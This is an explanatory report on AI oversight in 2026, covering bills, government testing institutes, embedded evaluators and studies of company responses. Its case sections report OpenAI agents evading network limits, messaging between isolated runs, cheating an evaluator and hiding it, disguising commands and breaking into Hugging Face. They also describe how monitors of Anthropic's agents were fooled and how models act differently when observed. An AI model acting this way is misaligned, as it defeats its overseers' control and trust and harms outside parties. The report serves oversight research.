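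The accord addresses internal use and says that models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. But it sends the findings to the company's own board and creates no legal duty to share them with anyone else, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Credit Suisse had similar layers of oversight, as well as a regulator. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

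Three proposals in Congress would go much further. Transformer (2026), a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how the regulator would work:

| | Status | Who checks the developer | What the government could stop |
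|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Private verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department, every six months in the July version | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The government, before release | Any advanced model it hasn't approved |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Dangerous models; it could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
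| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Agencies or licensed private bodies, and embedded evaluators | Releases, internal training and internal use |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company's own staff, auditor and board | Nothing |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have strong powers but little law specifying when to use them. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, puts the burden on the developer, who couldn't release a model until an official approved it. This would prevent the kind of delay that occurred at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But the developer would already have used the model internally for months before approval, and an understaffed agency could hold up harmless models.

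The SAFE AI Act is closest to the bank supervision that Wills recommends. Its evaluators would work for the government, so the developer couldn't end their access. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. An organisation in Hugging Face's position might then have a claim, which would give it a reason to investigate a break-in. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican backer.

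Trahan's position on state laws appears to have changed. The Great American AI Act, a draft that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, would have overridden some state laws on AI. It would also have protected private verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That protection would encourage organisations to become verifiers, but they would face few consequences for careless checks.

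Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing across the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that a developer would assess risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, instead of waiting for release. Government agencies or bodies they license would then test the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

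Under the new principles, the government could block a release, an internal training run or internal use if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". That test is broader than the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the draft bill from Anthropic that Kalkar and colleagues criticise. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. The principles are also a change from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, which would have had developers engage their own independent evaluators. Under the new principles, a regulator that learned of the incident could have stopped the model that used an employee's password.

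Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, but a bill regulating AI may still not become law. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, who expects the White House to veto any regulation and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen what inaction led to.

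### Who would do the work

A power to test models is useful only if the government employs people who can test them. Britain, the United States and the EU each have a body for this, but their published staffing and funding figures are not directly comparable.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | More than 125 staff (2025), who work on all of the AI Act and on promoting AI |
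| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | The Commission can require it |
| Power over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Investigations, fines, and restriction or recall in Europe |
| Main publications | Test results for named models, and free testing software | Evaluations of Chinese models, and technical guidance | The code of practice, and guidelines for developers |

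The UK institute has published the most about what individual models can do, but it can't compel a developer to do anything. The AI Office has only just gained its legal powers. CAISI has no legal powers and little money. At the $400,000 that Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs, $10 million would pay for 25 people and nothing else. Several of the proposals in Congress would still give much of the work to CAISI or a new body in the same department.

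The UK AI Security Institute has no legal powers, but it can still find out important things. In December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was well secured and had no planted weaknesses. The typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never taken over this network, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

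The result doesn't mean that the models could take over any company for $168, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. Real defenders might have noticed and stopped them. Still, the comparison with the earlier model shows how fast this ability grew. The institute, a public body, also concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

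A member of the public couldn't have run this test, because only the developer can provide a version without safeguards. OpenAI could have declined to provide one. A test on a simulated network shows what a model can do. To learn what the model has been doing on OpenAI's servers, the institute would need logs and interviews, and it has no legal right to either.

### Agreements between countries

International bodies know even less about the inside of AI companies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. The panel reviews research on AI's risks and benefits and reports once a year, but it can't tell governments what to do or inspect developers. At best it can give countries without their own institute a shared account of the evidence, though it will be hard for a yearly report to keep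 up with models that change every few weeks.

Amodei welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but only if the developer tells its government about the incident in time.

Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham (2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" in his 30 November speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, and Britain will pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. If countries agreed on what counts as an incident, they could compare reports that now follow different definitions. The G20 includes the United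 States and China, which makes an agreement more valuable but harder to reach, especially while Trump opposes strong regulation.

Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Until Parliament passes one, the UK institute will keep testing the models developers agree to show it.

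## Case reports: outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond giving models to a government institute and let a few outsiders examine how the companies use and control models internally. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, but none of these examinations has fully met that description so far.

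Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models can't replace visits by outside evaluators, partly because much of the risk depends on a company's own monitoring and rules. Apollo has a financial interest in this argument because it sells evaluation services, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument.

### One evaluator at Anthropic

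METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models, made the first visit. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. Some agent activity wasn't monitored, the system could mislabel other activity and so fail to check it, and fairly simple tricks fooled the monitors. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working through an API would probably have missed it.

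Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. But METR's report describes no agreed procedure for what would happen if the company refused to act. It also doesn't mention any test of what happens after an alarm, such as whether a person reads it in time to prevent harm.

METR published its findings and used them in a wider report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had a right to approve that report. The published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

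### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around restrictions on their network access. They exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

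OpenAI's engineers saw the first signs in May but understood them only in July. At one point the company deleted the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had relied on, but the agents set up another board within days of testing resuming. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a brief that the UN's scientific panel on AI published on 21 September. The panel called the incident an early warning of one route to loss of human control. It concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

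OpenAI has reported that its monitoring covers 99.9% of internal traffic. Even if that figure is right, the monitoring was little help here because the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. The company has since extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing.

After the incident, OpenAI let in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. They spent six days on site in July and August instead of the planned two, because early drafts of their report led to new questions. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

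The records were unreliable. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because test environments had reset or shut down early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found signs that agents had disguised the commands they ran.

The message board was also too long to read in full, since one person would need about 1,700 hours at five seconds per entry. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The investigators still reached a useful conclusion about the cause: one of the main drives of the agents under investigation was to find out how their scoring program worked.

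OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators explained how much the redactions mattered, which is better than leaving unexplained gaps. But OpenAI had chosen what they could see and could block most of what they wanted to publish.

Tests run by outsiders can also go wrong. OpenAI reported separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations run by two external partners. Evaluators who work inside an AI company will need to meet the same safety standards they are checking.

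### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In its next major assessment at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. The report raised concern about how close companies are to recursive self-improvement, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

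Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from seeing which research tasks AI does well. But a company protecting an ordinary trade secret could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind a redaction.

METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing this embarrassing conclusion, although it withheld much of the evidence. METR's access gave the public a second opinion besides the company's account, but the public must take much of it on trust.

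### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation GovAI, set out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator need to make before a visit.

| Choice | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any part of the developer's work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can reach, and model alignment |
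| Information | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| Duration | A fixed period, until the work is finished, or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
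| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the visit happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Escalation | No procedure, a senior employee, the board, or government | A senior employee first, then the board, then government if they fail to act |

The wide scope makes sense because checks on a finished model can miss problems that were visible during training. For example, the share of cases in which o3's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% while OpenAI was training the model to be more capable. Developers' own tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, even though it strongly tended to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

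No one has yet tried an embedded assessment of the limits on what AI agents can access. Developers may resist it because evaluators would learn exactly how the company protects its most sensitive systems.

Evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents because each can reveal errors in the others. An engineer might mention that everyone ignores a certain alarm, which wouldn't appear in a policy document. But staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere when an evaluator is around. Documents bring legal risks. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and AI companies may fear similar orders.

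Short visits leave long periods with no evaluator present. Suppose an evaluator makes one three-week visit to a company each year, and the company's model misuses an employee's password for nine days at a random time that year. The chance that the visit overlaps with the incident is about (21 + 9)/365, or 8%. She might still find it afterwards in the logs, if they are complete and she has time to look. Continuous assessment removes the gaps but needs more staff, and it gives evaluators longer to become friendly with the people they are checking.

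If the developer decides when evaluators visit, it may invite them only when it expects good results. Visits triggered by an incident avoid this problem, but someone has to report the incident first. Nuclear and food inspectors make surprise visits to see how a place works on an ordinary day. An AI company would need to vet the evaluators and prepare their computers beforehand, so an unannounced visit works best with a team it has already cleared.

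The developer's main worry is leaks, so its terms can require evaluators to use company laptops, forbid them to take copies away and make them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators bound by these terms could be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Evaluators need protection too, including a promise that the company won't sue them for honest work within the agreed scope.

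Before disclosure, the developer could correct errors and redact narrow kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings altogether. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but the public would hear mostly good news. Evaluators should at least be able to announce every visit, so that readers notice when no report follows.

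The recommended escalation route is cautious. Government would get involved only after the company's own procedures had failed, which could take too long if a dangerous model were already running. An evaluator who finds an urgent problem still depends on someone in the company to stop the model. The first developers to invite scrutiny also face a legal disadvantage, because they create evidence others could use against them, a risk they could avoid by refusing. A law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators would remove that disadvantage.

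### What companies promised, and what they have done

On 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators access that included desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed general support.

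Six days later, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and people from METR and Transluce, another non-profit evaluator. Both organisations could expect to carry out the embedded evaluations. Two of Charnock's co-authors also signed, so the letter and the paper are not fully independent endorsements of the idea.

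Anthropic's promise nearly meets the forum's condition that evaluators should see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments can see. But it allows more secrecy, because Anthropic could redact anything commercially sensitive, while the forum would protect only security, privacy, customers' information, public safety and "critical interests" in intellectual property. Anthropic did promise not to redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

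OpenAI published its own principles for assessors later in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that hackers could use, but much less for a finding about poor management.

On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

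- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run to date. It also plans a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
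- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

All four assessments could be valuable, but they fall short of the forum's conditions in several ways. Transluce has published the most useful account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| The forum's minimum conditions | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
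| Independent evaluators with editorial control and no payment tied to their findings | Transluce accepts no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI must approve its staff |
| Several organisations with different views and expertise | Four organisations, all working mainly on alignment and safeguards |
| Openness about methods and findings, narrow redactions, and direct contact with the board | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information; Transluce can contact a board committee directly |
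| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce's published terms don't mention protection from lawsuits |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, tests and records; Transluce says this isn't comparable to "employee-like" access |

Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, since outsiders have no other way to study them. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce will also report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

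If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise a concern with the evaluators privately. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

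Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service staff use to discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Those are reasonable answers for a pilot, but access without Slack falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

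Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire turned down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it does little to inform the public because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

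### What a few visits can prove

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a common objection to these arrangements. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, makes a similar point in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. He argues that an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. Auditors mainly need access to people, he says, and their team must have an expert for every role on the development team.

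The 2026 visits partly support his view, but they also show that a small team can do good work if it doesn't try to judge the whole company. The investigators at OpenAI had a huge number of records and had to rely on unreliable AI agents to sort them. The evaluator at Anthropic, working alone, produced solid evidence in three weeks because the question was narrow and there was a live system to attack.

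Such visits are much better at proving that a problem exists than at ruling one out. METR showed that Anthropic's staff had missed real weaknesses, and that finding doesn't require a larger sample. If METR had found nothing, there could still have been weaknesses in the parts of the system it didn't examine.

We also can't tell from the visits how common such weaknesses are across the industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to let evaluators in, and a company with more to hide might not. The visits don't show that embedded evaluators prevent incidents either. METR's work at Anthropic may have prevented one, but we can't observe what would have happened without it, and the OpenAI investigation came after the attack.

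A model's behaviour can also mislead an evaluator. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently on the same task depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. An evaluator working on a company laptop might therefore see slightly more cautious behaviour than a customer would.

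Chiodo suggests sampling what models do when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. An evaluator inside the company could both run tests and sample ordinary work, then compare the model's behaviour in the two settings. The chance to make that comparison is one of the best reasons to place evaluators inside companies.

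Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the visits "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

### Doubts about evaluators' independence

Chiodo worries that evaluators who have a desk and a badge, and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also wants auditors to have access to people, and it is hard to get candid information from them without spending time together.

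Charnock et al. suggest having evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings, in addition to rotation and waiting periods like those Wills proposes for government supervisors. Such review is the most practical remedy for now, because there are too few qualified evaluators to rotate often. It would help only if the colleagues could see enough of the evidence to disagree.

Redaction is a more direct threat. Some redaction is justified, since publishing the details of an unfixed security hole could help an attacker. Chiodo therefore goes too far in thinking that a company has "already lost the game" on safety if its first proposal reserves the right to withhold information. Edwards has a stronger objection, because she expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. For example, Anthropic decided which evidence in METR's November report was too useful to competitors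 to publish. An independent person with access to the full report could settle such disputes, or a government agency could receive the unredacted version.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing safety groups too close to the leading companies.

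Some outside evaluators have personal ties to AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

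METR's reply about Christiano defends the investigation well. But it doesn't cover METR's new work at OpenAI, which began after he joined the board, so METR should explain how it will handle the connection. Keeping the investigator off assessments of OpenAI would be a simple precaution.

The biases that critics describe would also work in different directions. Someone who believes AI may destroy humanity might exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends at the company might play it down. Neither makes a finding wrong, and the March visit uncovered flaws that Anthropic could check for itself. Broader judgements, such as whether a model is safe enough to use internally, depend more on the evaluator's views.

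The forum proposes involving several organisations with different views and publishing their disagreements. OpenAI's choice of four evaluators is a start, though all four specialise in technical AI safety. Curi mentions other candidates, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, but they compete fiercely and would be reluctant to show rivals anything important.

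An evaluator that relies on invitations also has a reason to soften its criticism. OpenAI still announced new work with METR 11 days after METR criticized Anthropic on 5 November, although OpenAI and METR had presumably been negotiating for some time. A better test will be whether Anthropic gives METR as much access next time.

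## Document studies: whether companies act on what outsiders find

The visits of 2026 covered only two companies, and both had invited the evaluators in. Researchers can learn how developers in general treat outsiders' findings by comparing what evaluators have published about AI models with what the developers have published in reply. This method doesn't require anyone to grant access, but it misses whatever either side keeps private.

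### What became of 1,120 findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues made such a comparison in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published in November 2026. They gathered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Then they narrowed the list in stages:

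| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Results that also met criteria for significant risk, fixed in advance | 179 |
| Significant risks with no specific and proportionate company response on public record | 154 |

The study used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so a company can't easily reply that it never considered the problem dangerous. But the count probably misses harms that the frameworks leave out, such as bad advice to teenagers.

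A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. A blog post promising to keep improving would not count. By this standard, only 25 significant findings had a response, and the other 86% had none.

Governments did little with the findings either. The Belfer Center researchers found some documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case involved binding action, partly because few authorities had the power to take it. The European Commission, for instance, gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, the last month the sample covers.

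Suppose someone applies the definitions to a case from April 2026, when outside testing had turned up a weakness in the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping hackers:

1. A published report by a government institute belongs in the sample.
2. The weakness is an adverse test result about a named model, and developers' frameworks generally treat cyberattacks as a severe risk, so it counts as a hazard.
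3. The coder checks it against the criteria for significant risk. A trick that reliably defeats the safeguards would probably meet them, while one that worked once might not.
4. The coder looks for a response. OpenAI said it had addressed the issue, and that its own campaign of outside attacks on the final version confirmed that the safeguards blocked every serious trick it had verified. This is specific enough to count, provided OpenAI publicly linked the change to the original finding.

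But the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether the final version worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The case could therefore count as a success even though no independent body had confirmed the fix. Some of the 25 documented responses may also lack independent confirmation.

The opposite error, missing a response that did happen, is probably more common. A company may fix a problem and tell nobody, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the flaws METR found in March, but those repairs would count only if the company published them and named METR's work as the reason. Brundage and colleagues observe that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Companies can have good reasons to leave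 out details, since a full description of a repair may help an attacker get around it. Companies also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the Belfer study came out.

The 86% therefore measures public accountability, not safety work. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 43% of the significant risks would still have had no response, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. Fixing a problem without disclosing it protects against blind spots but doesn't help validate safety claims or increase transparency.

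The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. An easy first step would be to require companies to reply to findings, as the US aviation regulator must reply to accident investigators. The 179 significant findings average about 51 a year across the industry, few enough for companies to answer publicly.

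### Scoring companies against their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

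The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A score of zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security. Some of the 11 barely develop models of their own, and a company might reasonably keep its defences secret. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no system for checking them.

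When the scorers disagreed, they wrote more specific criteria until they could agree on a yes or no. This makes the scores easier to reproduce but hides differences in quality. A company could earn the point for external testing whether it gave outside testers three days or three months.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made new commitments on frontier AI safety, and twelve companies have since published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes how the early ones worked. Each named dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research, and committed the developer to test for them. As a model came close to having one of these capabilities, the developer would protect its weights better and add safeguards to its use.

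Frameworks that share a structure may still set their thresholds in the wrong place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its safety practices often don't fit established risk management. Anyone who grades a framework therefore has to choose a standard that other experts may reject.

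The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the summer edition of a regular scorecard, reports the grades that seven expert reviewers gave nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The reviewers drew on public documents and companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and four of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
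|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies earned their best grades for sharing information, which reviewers can judge well from documents. All nine did badly on existential safety, meaning their plans for preventing a catastrophe that threatens humanity.

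The index's comments on who can stop a model are more useful than its grades, because a framework can set out detailed tests and still leave the chief executive free to ignore them. The index advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It remains unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

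Readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. A C could come from seven Cs or from three As, one C and three Fs. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the evidence. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel with more faith in the companies might have graded more generously, though that doesn't make these grades wrong. Publishing each reviewer's grades and reasons would help readers judge.

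Scorecards can also rank the same companies differently. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments and Anthropic on the safety index. Meta scored at least 60% on the commitments but got only a D+ on the index. The two scorecards covered different years, and Wang and colleagues scored whether a company had shown that it kept its promises, while the index reviewers judged whether its practices were good enough.

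Some of the evidence behind such grades is weak, because a company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its models without saying who they were or who judged the results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said in a survey that it had commissioned outside tests, but it didn't name the testers. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers, and its own experts then rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports.

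*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers did 68% of them internally. Developers also funded some of the organisations that did the rest. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports leave out details such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Without those details, a reader can't tell an independent evaluation from one the developer controlled.

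### Promises that companies changed

When a company changes a published commitment, anyone can compare the two versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, used to include a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. The company largely removed this commitment on 25 February 2026, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Anthropic's chief scientist said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

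The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. All four also used to ban military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

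Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if one developer stops and the rest carry on, a less careful company may release the same dangerous model a few months later. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and a company can nearly always point to a competitor close behind. If the pledge depends on competitors, the company itself also has to judge how advanced their unreleased models are, with little information and a strong interest in the answer.

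A company can weaken a promise without becoming less cautious in practice. Anthropic's delay to its next model and OpenAI's September pause both came after the index had stopped collecting evidence, and they suggest that the two companies were still willing to slow down when they saw a reason to. But outsiders have lost a written rule they could cite when they see a reason to slow down and the company doesn't. California now requires large developers to explain important changes to their frameworks, but this doesn't restore the earlier promise.

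### What the public record leaves out

The evaluations that researchers can count are a selected sample. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over evaluators' publications. If a developer blocks a serious finding, it never enters a sample like the Belfer Center's, and the developer's record looks better. Academics who test models from outside face no such veto, but they may be more likely to publish an alarming result than a dull one. These two effects bias the sample in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is.

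A company's silence is even harder to interpret when it publishes almost nothing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also includes models from as far back as 2021, which were far less capable, so we can infer little from the overall share about the newest ones. Still, customers deciding whether to trust one of the other 826 models have no published safety result to check.

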